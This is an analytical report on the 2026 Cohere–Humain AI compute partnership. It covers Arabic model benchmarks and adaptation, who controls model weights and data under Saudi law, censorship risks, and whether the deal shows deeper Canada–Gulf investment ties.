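In September 2026 Humain unveiled its newest Arabic model, humain-m3, which the Shanghai company MiniMax made by training its own open model further on more than a trillion tokens of Arabic, according to Dou, in *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World's First Arabic LLM Built on China's MiniMax-M3*. The model has 428 billion weights but uses only about 23 billion of them for any one token. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so a trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or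 less than three hours on Cohere's 16,000 GPUs. A real run would be less efficient and would need trials beforehand, but Humain does not need 50 megawatts to adapt a model to Arabic.

### How good is their Arabic?

One recent test includes small models from both companies, and neither did well. *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,471 short conversations about daily life in 13 Arab countries, each in both Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, and the local dialect. The model must pick the culturally appropriate reply from three, so guessing scores 33.3%. Native speakers revised the conversations and made the three replies similar in length and tone to keep style from revealing the answer.

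| Model | Standard Arabic | Dialect | Dialect, with region and country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Hala-9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| ALLaM 7B | 41.8% | 39.8% | 47.1% |
| Cohere's Arabic 7B | 35.5% | 34.2% | 35.7% |

Cohere's model scored barely better than guessing. Its small size does little to explain this, since Hala-9B, another Arabic model, scored higher and is only slightly larger. The test method may have lowered its score, because Al Kautsar and colleagues wrote the instructions in English and scored the small models by the probability they gave each reply, rather than by answers the models wrote. The test also left out Command A and ALLaM 34B, so it is a poor guide to what the companies could build by 2028.

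In *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a much smaller test, Nacar (2025) gave Humain Chat 23 prompts five times each and had three AI models grade the answers out of 5. The answers averaged 4.92 for creative writing and 4.21 for dialect, the lowest of the six categories. AI graders can be generous, so the gap between categories is more informative than the scores.

Business tasks matter more to Cohere. In *HELM Arabic Enterprise*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2026) tested Command A, ALLaM and many other models on writing company news, solving finance problems and answering questions about United Arab Emirates law. They do not discuss Command A's or ALLaM's scores individually, but they found that open models specialised in Arabic did worse than the others, perhaps because the specialised models were older. They had found the same pattern on school exams and other general tests in *HELM Arabic*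 (2025).

The legal results suggest that Cohere's existing search software could be useful. The best model scored 0.99 out of 1 when the prompt included the relevant statute, but the best score without it was 0.495. A bank that wants a reliable legal assistant therefore gains more from software that finds the right law than from a model trained to memorise it.

Humain-m3 has the highest published scores of Humain's models. Humain says the model averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, compared with 87.34% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 87.30% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), in *MiniMax M3“入籍”沙特* (2026). It scored 9.03 points higher than the MiniMax model it started from, so the extra Arabic training evidently helped.

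The two-point lead over the American models means less. The Jais Team's *Jais 3* (2026), from a university in Abu Dhabi and its partners, describes an audit of 15 sets of Arabic test questions in which 5.3% of the questions were faulty. One gave the number of NATO members as 15. *Mizan* (2026), which introduces a test of Iraqi Arabic, adds that the established tests cover only standard Arabic and that the best models already score about as high as those tests allow. A model can therefore lead on them and still misunderstand a customer in Jeddah who speaks the local dialect.

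Humain also has a new financial interest in the results of such tests. Wamda's *Arabic.AI secures strategic investment from HUMAIN* (2026) reports that Humain has invested in Arabic.AI, which helped develop both HELM leaderboards and whose model leads them. The investment came after both sets of results, so it does not cast doubt on them, but it is a reason to read later editions of the leaderboards more carefully.

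### How to adapt a model to Arabic

An employee in Riyadh might tell an office assistant *ana abghi aqaddim talab annual leave* ("I want to submit an annual leave request"), a sentence from one of Cohere's speech examples. *Abghi* ("I want") is Gulf Arabic; the standard Arabic word is *urid*. "Annual leave" is in English, as it often is in Gulf offices. Whisper changed *abghi* to *urid* when it transcribed the recording. It made similar changes throughout the passage, and its word error rate was 51.2%, compared with 5.9% for Transcribe Arabic.

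A text model trained mostly on English has a related problem. *Abghi* appears too rarely in its training data for it to predict well what should follow, so it may misinterpret the request or reply in stiff, formal Arabic.

The sentence can also take more computing to process. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, keeps common English words whole. Bari and colleagues found that Llama 2's tokenizer often breaks Arabic into single letters. The four Arabic words here have 14 letters in Arabic script, so the sentence could become 16 tokens, 14 for the letters and two for "annual" and "leave". A tokenizer that kept the Arabic words whole would produce only six. GPUs do about the same work for every token, so the 16-token version takes about 2.7 times as much computing.

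Developers can fix this by adding Arabic words and word parts to the tokenizer. Each new token needs its own set of weights, and SDAIA's team found that the model learned much faster if these started as the average of the weights for the pieces that the old tokenizer split it into. *Second Language (Arabic) Acquisition of LLMs via Progressive Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) describes a model with added Arabic vocabulary that produces Arabic text three times as fast as its predecessor. Newer models often don't need this step. The Jais Team skipped it because its starting model already split Arabic efficiently, and Cohere may be able to skip it too, since it designed Command for many languages.

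The developer then continues the original training on a large amount of Arabic. Too much Arabic can make the model forget what it learned in English, so SDAIA used 55% English and code and 45% Arabic. SDAIA also could not find enough Arabic, so half of its 540 billion Arabic tokens were machine translations from English. Translations can teach a model that *ijaza* means "leave", but not how a Saudi employee would ask for it. The shortage persists in *Jais 3*, where natural Arabic web text and literature made up only about 19% of the training mixture, and translated or artificial Arabic about 38%.

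After that, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, so it learns to ask the employee for dates instead of adding another sentence to the request. Many of those examples should be written in dialect by people who speak it.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model might try to file hundreds of leave requests in a test system, and a program would reward the attempts that recorded the right dates. The Jais Team rewards its models this way for tasks that a program can check. Rewards for politeness or cultural fit are harder to design, because someone has to decide what counts as a good answer.

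Finally, the developer tests the model in standard Arabic, in each dialect it is supposed to handle, and again in English to see which abilities it has lost. Adaptation can work very well. The six Jais 3 models score 9 to 35 points higher on Arabic tests than the models they were adapted from, and the largest is competitive with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. The Jais Team gives the weights away, so Humain and Cohere will have to offer something better. Private Saudi data on banking, health or government work may be their best chance of doing that.

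### What Cohere did in Japan and South Korea

In 2024 Cohere and Fujitsu released Takane, a Japanese model for businesses, built on Cohere's Command R+. Fujitsu reported that Takane led a Japanese leaderboard in understanding meaning and analysing sentences. Customers can run it in a private environment, which suits banks and government offices.

Fujitsu sells Takane under its own brand. It also invested in Cohere and obtained exclusive rights to provide the services they develop together, but exclusive sales rights don't include ownership of the weights. Cohere presumably kept its rights in Command R+, and a partner in Fujitsu's position could lose the right to use the base model if its licence ended.

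Cohere and LG CNS produced a Korean model with 7 billion weights in 2025 and then one with 111 billion, the same size as Command A. LG CNS said the larger model beat several OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time on reasoning tests and could run on two GPUs. Both companies reported these results themselves and had a commercial interest in them.

The Korean case resembles Humain's more closely, because LG's research arm already had its own model family, Exaone. Cohere has therefore worked with a partner that had a rival model before. Unlike LG, Humain also supplies Cohere with compute, which gives it more bargaining power over who gets the weights.

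### Humain's other model partners

Middle East AI News called the Cohere deal Humain's first significant move to build Saudi sovereign models with an outside developer. Within eight weeks, Humain announced three more model partnerships.

| Partner | What Humain gets | Position on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere, 9 July 2026 | Joint Arabic, sector and business models | Not disclosed |
| Mistral, 24 August | Joint models that perform strongly in Arabic, and local models for cybersecurity and voice | Promotes open weights that customers can adapt and own |
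| Reflection AI, early September | Reflection's open-weight models, hosted in Saudi Arabia | Open |
| MiniMax, 3 September | humain-m3, which Humain commissioned | Humain plans to publish them |

The deals leave Cohere with no exclusive role in Humain's Arabic models. Mistral will work on voice, where Cohere had just released Transcribe Arabic. Mistral and Humain will also jointly plan sales to regulated industries. Cohere wants the same customers but has announced no joint sales plan with Humain.

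Humain's arrangement with Reflection AI is looser. The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026) reports that Humain will host Reflection's models, but the two are still exploring whether to customise them and whether Reflection will buy computing power. Humain also agreed in November 2025 to deploy xAI's Grok models in Saudi Arabia, according to its release on that deal (2025).

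Humain seems to want many interchangeable models, which it offers through its Humain Node platform. According to Middle East AI News (2026), the aim is to let customers change models without rebuilding the systems around them. This is good for customers but weakens Cohere's position, because Humain can offer humain-m3 or a Mistral model instead if the joint work goes slowly. Judging by the public terms, Cohere is also free to look for other Arabic partners.

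### Who would control Cohere's own models?

Cohere may train or run Command at Humain's site as well as build joint models there, so control of Command and control of the joint models are separate questions. The entries in the table are inferences from the public terms and the law.

| | Cohere's own models | Joint models |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights? | Cohere, with working copies on Humain's machines | Not disclosed; Humain will probably want a copy |
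| Who can see users' data? | Possibly Humain, if Cohere serves customers from the site | Whoever runs the model |
| Whose courts can order access? | Saudi courts for the site; Canadian and US courts for Cohere | The same, depending on which company holds the data |
| Who decides what the model may say? | Cohere, within Saudi law for users there | Whoever does the final training and sets the filters |

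Cohere would still own Command, but during training the model's weights would be in the memory of machines that Humain operates, where someone might copy them. Cohere can encrypt the saved copies and keep the keys in Canada. Protecting the weights while they are in use is harder because a GPU ordinarily cannot calculate with encrypted numbers.

Recent Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which decrypts data only inside a protected part of the hardware and lets the customer check that nobody has tampered with it. This should stop most of a host's staff from reading the customer's data. It is weaker against someone with physical access to the server, which a data centre's owner has. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue described an attack called TEE.fail, in which cheap equipment attached to a server's memory extracted the secret keys that these protections rely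 on.

Customers' data is easier to keep away from Humain. Training need not involve any customer's files, and Canadian or German customers can use a copy of Command hosted in their own country even if Cohere trained it in Saudi Arabia. Their data would be at risk if Cohere also processed their requests at the Saudi site.

Humain would have little influence over what Command says outside Saudi Arabia. It would not choose the training data or the graders, so to change the model's answers it would have to tamper with the training run, and Cohere would have a good chance of noticing. Cohere might still avoid offending a supplier it depended on. For users in Saudi Arabia, Cohere could add instructions or filters to satisfy local law without changing the weights other customers receive.

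### Who would control the joint models?

Ownership of the joint models is a hard problem because an adapted model keeps most of the original's abilities. If Cohere trains Command further on Arabic and gives Humain the resulting file, Humain gets nearly everything Command can do, including in English. A licence could forbid other uses, but Cohere would have trouble checking that Humain complied. Cohere might therefore offer an older or smaller base model, or keep the weights and let Humain only sell access. It might also start from ALLaM, in which case Humain would risk giving away its own model.

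Humain will probably want more than access to the models. Its chief executive said in November that it will own its entire "stack", from data centres to applications (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). A recent case also shows the risk of not having a copy of the weights. In June 2026, a US export-control order suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, and worldwide service resumed only in July, according to Wallstreetcn.

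If Humain holds the joint weights, it can also change what the model says. A few days of further training can make a model refuse a topic or give a preferred account of it. Humain already does this final training on models built by others. It intends to do safety training on humain-m3 before publishing the weights, and "safety" can include blocking criticism of a government as well as instructions for building weapons.

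Publishing the model would at least let outsiders examine it. Researchers could compare humain-m3 with MiniMax's original and see which answers had changed. With a closed service, they can only send questions and guess at the reasons for the replies.

### What Saudi law allows

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, enforced since September 2024, applies to any processing of personal data in the kingdom. It would cover a foreign customer's staff records if Cohere processed them at Humain's site. The law requires a legal basis for processing, such as consent, restricts transfers abroad and allows fines of up to 5 million riyals, about US$1.3 million. When Humain launched its chatbot, it said the service complies fully with Saudi rules, according to Arab Times' *Saudi-backed Humain rolls out Arabic-focused AI platform* (2025).

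The law gives less protection against the state. An organisation may give personal data to a public body without the person's consent for security purposes or to meet a judicial requirement. SDAIA, which supervises the law, is part of the same government that controls Humain. Because the law concerns personal data, it does little to keep model weights secret, and Cohere would have to protect them through contracts and trade-secret law.

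A proposed Global AI Hub Law could change which country's courts have authority over data held in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi communications regulator published a draft in April 2025 that would create three kinds of data centre with special legal status. In the first, a foreign government could run its own site under its own law, somewhat like an embassy. In the second, it could have an approved operator run the site under an agreement with Saudi Arabia. In the third, a Saudi provider would host customers' data under the law of a foreign country that the kingdom had approved, and Saudi courts would help enforce that country's orders.

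The third arrangement would fit Cohere best because Canadian law could govern customers' data at Humain's site if Saudi Arabia approved Canada. But the proposal was still a draft in late 2025, and Humain's site would also have to qualify. Unless the proposal is enacted and both conditions are met, Cohere has to plan for ordinary Saudi law.

### Surveillance and censorship

Critics can argue that a model is hardly sovereign for its users if a foreign state owns the data center it runs in. This objection applies more strongly to Humain than to an ordinary state-owned company because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia's prime minister, chairs its board, according to Wallstreetcn. An official who wanted something from Humain's machines might not need a court order.

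There is good evidence that Saudi officials have sought private data from technology companies. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, in a case about access to the accounts of the Saudi government's critics. That case involved recruiting people inside a foreign company, and a state that owns the company hosting the data would have an easier way to get it. The case is not evidence that Humain has misused any customer's data.

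The evidence on censorship is mostly about the law. Saudi Arabia's cybercrime law allows up to five years in prison for producing or sending material that harms public order, religious values or public morals. These terms are broad enough that any company running a chatbot for Saudi users has reason to filter its answers cautiously. Humain (2025) advertised its chatbot as fluent in Islamic culture, values and heritage. Many users may want this fluency, and it is different from suppressing political criticism, but both involve deciding which answers to reward in training.

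Cohere can reply that customers don't have to trust the host. They can install Cohere's software on their own machines, without any outside connection, so that Humain sees none of their data. Anyone can download the weights of Transcribe Arabic, for example, and run them on consumer hardware. For customers that prefer a hosted service, Cohere sells Model Vault, a private cloud service with dedicated machines. Contracts can also provide for audits, bar Humain's staff from reading data, and require Humain to tell Cohere about government requests.

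Private installation is the strongest of these protections because it removes Humain from the arrangement. Encryption works well for stored data but less well for data in use. Contracts are the weakest, since a Saudi court or security agency can override them and may forbid Humain from telling anyone. Neither company has published the safeguards that will apply to Cohere's 50 megawatts.

A Saudi company that installs a joint model privately can keep its files from Humain, but it remains subject to Saudi courts and speech laws. Private installation also doesn't help Cohere during training, when the weights have to be on Humain's machines.

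## Does the deal show deepening Canada–Gulf investment ties?

The deal is good evidence that Canadian and Saudi companies are doing more business together, but weak evidence of deeper investment ties. Under the public terms, Humain spends its money in Saudi Arabia and Cohere uses the computing capacity Humain builds, so no Saudi capital has to enter Canada. The UAE has promised to invest far more in Canada itself, but it had apparently invested none of that money by the summer of 2026.

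### From the 2018 rift to Carney's visit

In 2018 Chrystia Freeland, then Canada's foreign minister, criticised Saudi Arabia for jailing women's rights activists. The kingdom expelled Canada's ambassador, suspended new trade and investment, and recalled thousands of Saudi students from Canada, according to ABC News' *Canada's Carney defends his visit to Saudi Arabia and slams criticism from afar* (2026). But oil and military vehicles kept moving between the two countries, as Desai and Fenton (2026) point out in *Gulf billionaire dictators are looking to cash in on Mark Carney's investment bonanza*.

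Canada and Saudi Arabia restored their ambassadors in 2023, and Canadian ministers began visiting to look for business. Maninder Sidhu, the trade minister, went to Riyadh in January 2026, where companies and colleges signed agreements worth about C$600 million. Global Affairs Canada's *Minister Sidhu advances Canada's commercial ties with Saudi Arabia* (2026) attributes more than C$580 million of that to agreements between Ontario's Niagara College and three Saudi education bodies. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, visited in February and met companies including Humain. The Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes the trip as groundwork for future agreements and investments.

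Prime Minister Mark Carney arrived in Jeddah on 8 July, the first Canadian prime minister to visit Saudi Arabia in 26 years. Jeff Steiner, who chairs the Canada-Saudi Arabia Business Council, called the visit a "high-water mark" for relations. Thomas Juneau, a University of Ottawa professor who studies the region, told the Canadian Press that Saudi Arabia was willing to deepen relations but that Canada was "not high on their priority list" (BNN Bloomberg's *Carney in Saudi Arabia seeking economic partnership amid human rights concerns* (2026)).

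The thaw probably made the Humain deal possible, because a Saudi state company was unlikely to take on a large Canadian customer while Saudi Arabia was refusing new trade with Canada. Carney's visit probably mattered less, since Cohere already had an office in Riyadh and a large Saudi client by then. The visit looks more like an occasion to announce the deal than the reason for it.

During the 2018 rift with Canada, Saudi Arabia stopped new business but left some existing business alone. If it did the same in another dispute, Cohere might keep its first 50 megawatts but lose the chance to expand over the following years.

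### What the visit produced

Canada counts 13 commercial agreements and MOUs from the visit, worth more than C$1 billion. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia-Canada Investment Forum opens with signing of 15 MoUs* (2026) and Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia, Canada sign MoUs to boost cooperation* (2026), which cites the Saudi state news agency, give the Saudi count as 15. Canada listed two partnerships separately, Cohere's with Humain and BlackBerry's with Aramco Digital, and adding them would bring its total to 15. But the Saudi figure is for signed documents, and BlackBerry had only begun talks, so the match may be a coincidence.

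Most of the 13 deals seem to involve Canadians selling their skills in Saudi Arabia. Canadian engineering firms will work on mines, roads and rail lines, health technology companies will supply systems for monitoring patients, and colleges will train Saudi workers. Canada earns export income from such contracts, but the Saudi buyers don't acquire any assets in Canada.

Eric Duncan, the opposition Conservatives' foreign affairs critic, dismissed the deals as "non-binding aspirational documents", according to a Canadian Press report on CJME. That description may be too sweeping, since the 13 deals include commercial agreements as well as MOUs. But the government's announcement does not give each deal's value or separate the binding ones from the rest, so outsiders can't tell how much of the C$1 billion is firm.

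The two governments also signed their own MOUs. One, on AI investment and skills, covers joint investment in selected sectors, trade missions, technical cooperation and advanced training. The joint statement includes no budget for it (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). An energy MOU is more relevant to investment in Canada because it covers Canadian projects to export liquefied natural gas. The governments will also negotiate a tax treaty, which should keep companies and workers from paying tax on the same income in both countries.

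### The investment treaty

Canada and Saudi Arabia are also negotiating a Foreign Investment Promotion and Protection Agreement (FIPA). Canadian treaties of this type usually require each government to treat the other country's investors fairly and to compensate them if it seizes their property. Investors can generally take a dispute to international arbitration instead of local courts.

Official Canadian texts from the same visit give different dates for finishing the treaty talks. The joint statement gives early 2027 and the Prime Minister of Canada said the first quarter of 2027 in his closing remarks, but his office's news release gives the end of 2027. The joint statement deserves more weight because both governments agreed on its wording, but the later date may be more realistic. Either way, the countries would still have to sign and ratify the treaty, so it may not be in force when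 Cohere's capacity is due to open.

A FIPA might not help Cohere much with the Humain deal. These treaties protect investments, and Canada's usually exclude claims for money that arise only from a contract to buy goods or services. Cohere's office in Riyadh would probably qualify as an investment, but its right to use Humain's GPUs might not unless Cohere also owned equipment at the site. If Humain delivered late or raised the price, Cohere would have to rely on whatever remedies its contract provides.

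### What the UAE and Qatar have promised

The largest Gulf promise to Canada came from the UAE. During Prime Minister Carney's visit to Abu Dhabi in November 2025, his office announced the UAE's "historic decision to invest $70 billion" (US$50 billion) in Canada. The Abu Dhabi Media Office called the same commitment an investment framework worth "up to" US$50 billion. Under that wording, the UAE could invest much less without breaking its promise.

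The full pledge is about eight times the UAE's existing stock of direct investment in Canada, which the Government of Canada's *Canada deepens bilateral and trade ties with United Arab Emirates* (2025) puts at C$8.8 billion in 2024.

Little of this seems to have happened so far. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing three anonymous officials, that the UAE had not yet invested any of the money. According to i24NEWS's *Canada tells UAE it has no projects ready for billions in pledged investment* (2026), which summarises that report, Emirati officials came to Ottawa in mid-June looking for opportunities, but Canada's Major Projects Office, which tries to speed up large developments, told them it had no projects ready.

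Jean Charest, a former premier of Quebec who co-chairs the UAE-Canada Business Council, replied that the office was "only one bucket of potential projects". He said all investors were getting the same answer and the Emiratis were interested in energy projects, including a proposed pipeline from Alberta to British Columbia. Charest therefore disputed the refusal's importance, but apparently not that it had happened. If the officials are right, the delay in June was on Canada's side and doesn't show that the UAE was reluctant to invest.

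In October, after 47 days of negotiation, Canada and the UAE signed a trade agreement that should remove or reduce tariffs on more than 99% of Canada's current exports to the UAE. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney launches new Strategic Partnership with the UAE* (2026) claims "significant progress" on the C$70 billion. The first item it lists is an MOU between the Dubai ports company DP World and two Canadian transport organisations on a possible trade corridor through the Port of Churchill in northern Manitoba. The second is a framework for energy cooperation between Masdar, an Emirati renewable energy company, and a Canadian government department. Both could lead to large investments, but neither is an investment yet.

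A month later, Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, still described investments under the pledge as in the pipeline (Rahman, 2026, *Canadian Finance Minister says his country and the UAE are 'open for business'*). He expected deals in critical minerals, energy and AI. There appears to be no public total of UAE investment since the pledge.

Qatar's commitments are vaguer. Fitzgerald reports that Qatar signed a strategic partnership with Canada in January 2026 to speed up investment in both directions in AI, quantum computing, defence and other sectors. Neither country appears to have published how much Qatar has invested or agreed to invest. Qatar may also have less to spend abroad than it expected when it signed, because the war with Iran has since cut most of its gas exports.

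### The Toronto summit and the pension funds

Carney invited Gulf investors to the first Canada Investment Summit, held in Toronto in September 2026. Desai and Fenton report that officials from the PIF, Humain's majority owner, attended. The UAE's trade minister brought a delegation of senior investors and met Carney, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات وكندا تدفعان شراكتهما الاقتصادية إلى آفاق أوسع* (2026).

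The government announced nearly C$500 billion in commitments from the summit. Most of it came from Canadian institutions, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *The first Canada Investment Summit unleashes nearly $500 billion of new investment in Canada* (2026):

| Source | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Canada's largest banks | Nearly C$325bn in financing |
| Canadian pension funds, insurers and other institutions | Nearly C$100bn |
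| Investment funds, the largest named being Power Sustainable and Radical Ventures | More than C$14bn |

These three groups account for almost 90% of the total, which leaves roughly C$60 billion for everyone else. Xinhua's *Inaugural Canada Investment Summit secures nearly 360 bln USD in new investment commitments* (2026) mentions no Gulf money, and neither the PIF nor an Emirati fund appears to have announced a commitment at the summit. The PIF may still invest, since investors often take longer than a two-day summit to choose a project, but the headline figure is not evidence of Gulf investment in Canada.

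It also overstates how much new investment Canada can expect from anyone. Almost two-thirds of it is bank financing, much of which borrowers will have to repay. Banks will provide this financing over up to ten years and would presumably have lent some of it without a summit.

Carney also announced in Jeddah that Champagne would lead a delegation of Canadian pension funds to Saudi Arabia "in the coming months". The funds manage about C$2 trillion. As of early December 2026 there is no public sign that the delegation has gone.

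Wealth Professional's *What could Canada-Saudi deal mean for Canadian pension funds?* describes the trip's aim as finding long-term investments in Saudi Arabia, especially in energy and AI. The main purpose is therefore to invest Canadian savings in Saudi projects, though the trip is sometimes mentioned alongside efforts to attract Gulf money. Humain is looking for outside investors, so Canadian pension funds could conceivably end up financing the data centre that Cohere uses.

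### Which way would the money go?

Fitzgerald's report on the Cohere deal is headlined "Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration". The accuracy of that claim depends on what counts as investment.

Statisticians would record Cohere's payments to Humain as a Canadian import of services rather than as investment, because a company that rents computing power owns no new asset when the rental ends. A Saudi fund invests in Canada when it buys part of a Canadian company or pays to build something there, because it then owns an asset in Canada and expects a return on it. Likewise, a Canadian pension fund that buys part of a Saudi data centre is investing abroad.

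The table applies these distinctions to the main announcements.

| Announcement | Type | Direction of payment | Has money moved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's capacity for Cohere | Purchase of a service | Canada to Saudi Arabia | No public payment; capacity not yet open |
| Niagara College's agreements | Sale of a service | Saudi Arabia to Canada | Unknown |
| UAE's C$70bn pledge | Investment in Canada | UAE to Canada | None by July 2026, according to officials; no public total since |
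| Qatar's partnership | Investment both ways | Both | No public total |
| Pension fund delegation | Canadian investment abroad | Canada to Saudi Arabia | No sign of any |

Humain's spending on the data centre would be an investment by a Saudi company in Saudi Arabia. Cohere's Riyadh office is a Canadian investment abroad, and probably a small one. The clearest Saudi investment in Canada involving either company is the stake in Cohere held by Aramco's fund Prosperity7, which first invested before the July deal.

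The commercial tie could still be substantial. At the prices Cohere is paying in British Columbia, the full 50 megawatts would cost C$700 million to C$1 billion a year. Canada imported C$2.1 billion of goods from Saudi Arabia in 2024, according to Global Affairs Canada, so Cohere's rent could equal a third to almost half of that. No other announcement from the visit seems likely to send as much Canadian money to Saudi Arabia each year. But Cohere may rent less capacity or pay a lower price.

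Fitzgerald also describes the UAE pledge and Qatar's partnership, which are better evidence for the headline than the Humain deal. Canada's governmental ties with the Gulf have clearly grown closer. Canada signed a FIPA with the UAE in November 2025 and a trade agreement in October 2026, and it is negotiating with Saudi Arabia. These agreements make investment easier but don't oblige anyone to invest. The UAE's pledge is also weak evidence of what Saudi Arabia will do, because Saudi Arabia has its own priorities and its own sovereign wealth fund, the PIF. The PIF is currently trying to restrain spending by its companies, which makes a large new programme in Canada less likely.

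Commercial deals can lead to investment. If Humain, its planned venture fund or the PIF bought a stake in Cohere, or paid for a data centre in Canada, Fitzgerald's headline would fit the deal much better.

### The human rights dispute

Many critics of Carney's visit objected to closer ties with the Saudi government, regardless of which country invests in the other. Desai and Fenton argue that Gulf investment in Canada would enrich authoritarian rulers and offer them "impunity for their crimes". They cite arbitrary arrests, unfair trials, torture, discrimination against women and LGBTQ+ people, and Saudi attacks on food, water and health facilities in Yemen. One of their examples is a retired teacher whom a Saudi court sentenced to death in 2023 for criticising the authorities on Twitter, where he had ten followers. In 2024, a court replaced the death sentence with 30 years in prison.

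The Raoul Wallenberg Centre for Human Rights, in Montreal, called on Canada to press Saudi Arabia to lift the travel ban on Raif Badawi, a blogger whom the kingdom imprisoned for ten years and flogged over his writing. Saudi Arabia released him in 2022 but has not let him join his wife and children in Quebec.

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who hosted Carney, also chairs Humain's board. US intelligence concluded that he probably approved the 2018 killing of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, though Saudi Arabia denies that he did. Critics who object to doing business with the crown prince therefore have reason to object to Cohere's deal as well as to the visit.

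Carney told reporters in Jeddah that "lecturing countries from afar is an ineffective strategy" and added that it was "satisfying". He said engaging with a government did not mean endorsing it. According to Wealth Professional, he also said engagement can work but does not always do so. Foreign Minister Anita Anand said she had raised human rights and consular cases in her own meetings. Carney would not say what he had raised in private about Badawi.

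As evidence, Carney cited a consular case he had raised earlier that week with the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. He said Erdoğan had dealt with it "favorably", and argued that he could not have achieved this from Ottawa. The example is some support for meeting leaders in person, but Carney did not identify the case, so nobody can check what happened. Turkey is also a NATO ally, and Erdoğan may have had reasons to do Canada a favour that the Saudi crown prince doesn't have.

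Canada's experience with Saudi Arabia since 2018 also gives Carney some support. Canada lost its ambassador there and several years of new business after publicly criticizing the kingdom, and Badawi still served ten years in prison. Nelson Wiseman, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, told the Associated Press that Carney was being realistic about what preaching to authoritarian leaders can accomplish.

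But quiet diplomacy has not visibly done better. By the time Carney visited, Canada had again had an ambassador in Riyadh for about three years, and Badawi still could not leave Saudi Arabia. That week, the Canadian Press described the kingdom's rights record as "only getting worse". The thaw evidently did not prevent this decline, though it may not have caused it.

The critics' examples show that the abuses are serious, but not that Saudi Arabia would commit fewer of them if Canadian companies stayed away. Canada's trade in goods with the kingdom was about C$4.1 billion in 2024, which is tiny relative to Saudi Arabia's C$1.8 trillion economy, so Canada probably can't change much by withholding business. Critics can still argue that Canada should not profit from the relationship or help the Saudi government look respectable, even if refusing would not change Saudi behaviour.

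Duncan, the Conservative critic, took a position between the two. He accepted that Saudi Arabia was an important partner, but called Carney "quite evasive" about human rights and said a strong relationship should include the ability to raise them.

Criticising Saudi Arabia publicly may become harder for Canada as business grows. Closer ties give the kingdom more to withhold, even if they also give Canada more influence in Riyadh, as Carney argues. In 2018, Saudi Arabia punished Freeland's criticism by recalling students and freezing new trade. If Cohere is training its main models at Humain's site in 2028, a minister who wants to criticise the kingdom in public will have to consider how that might affect Canada's leading AI company.
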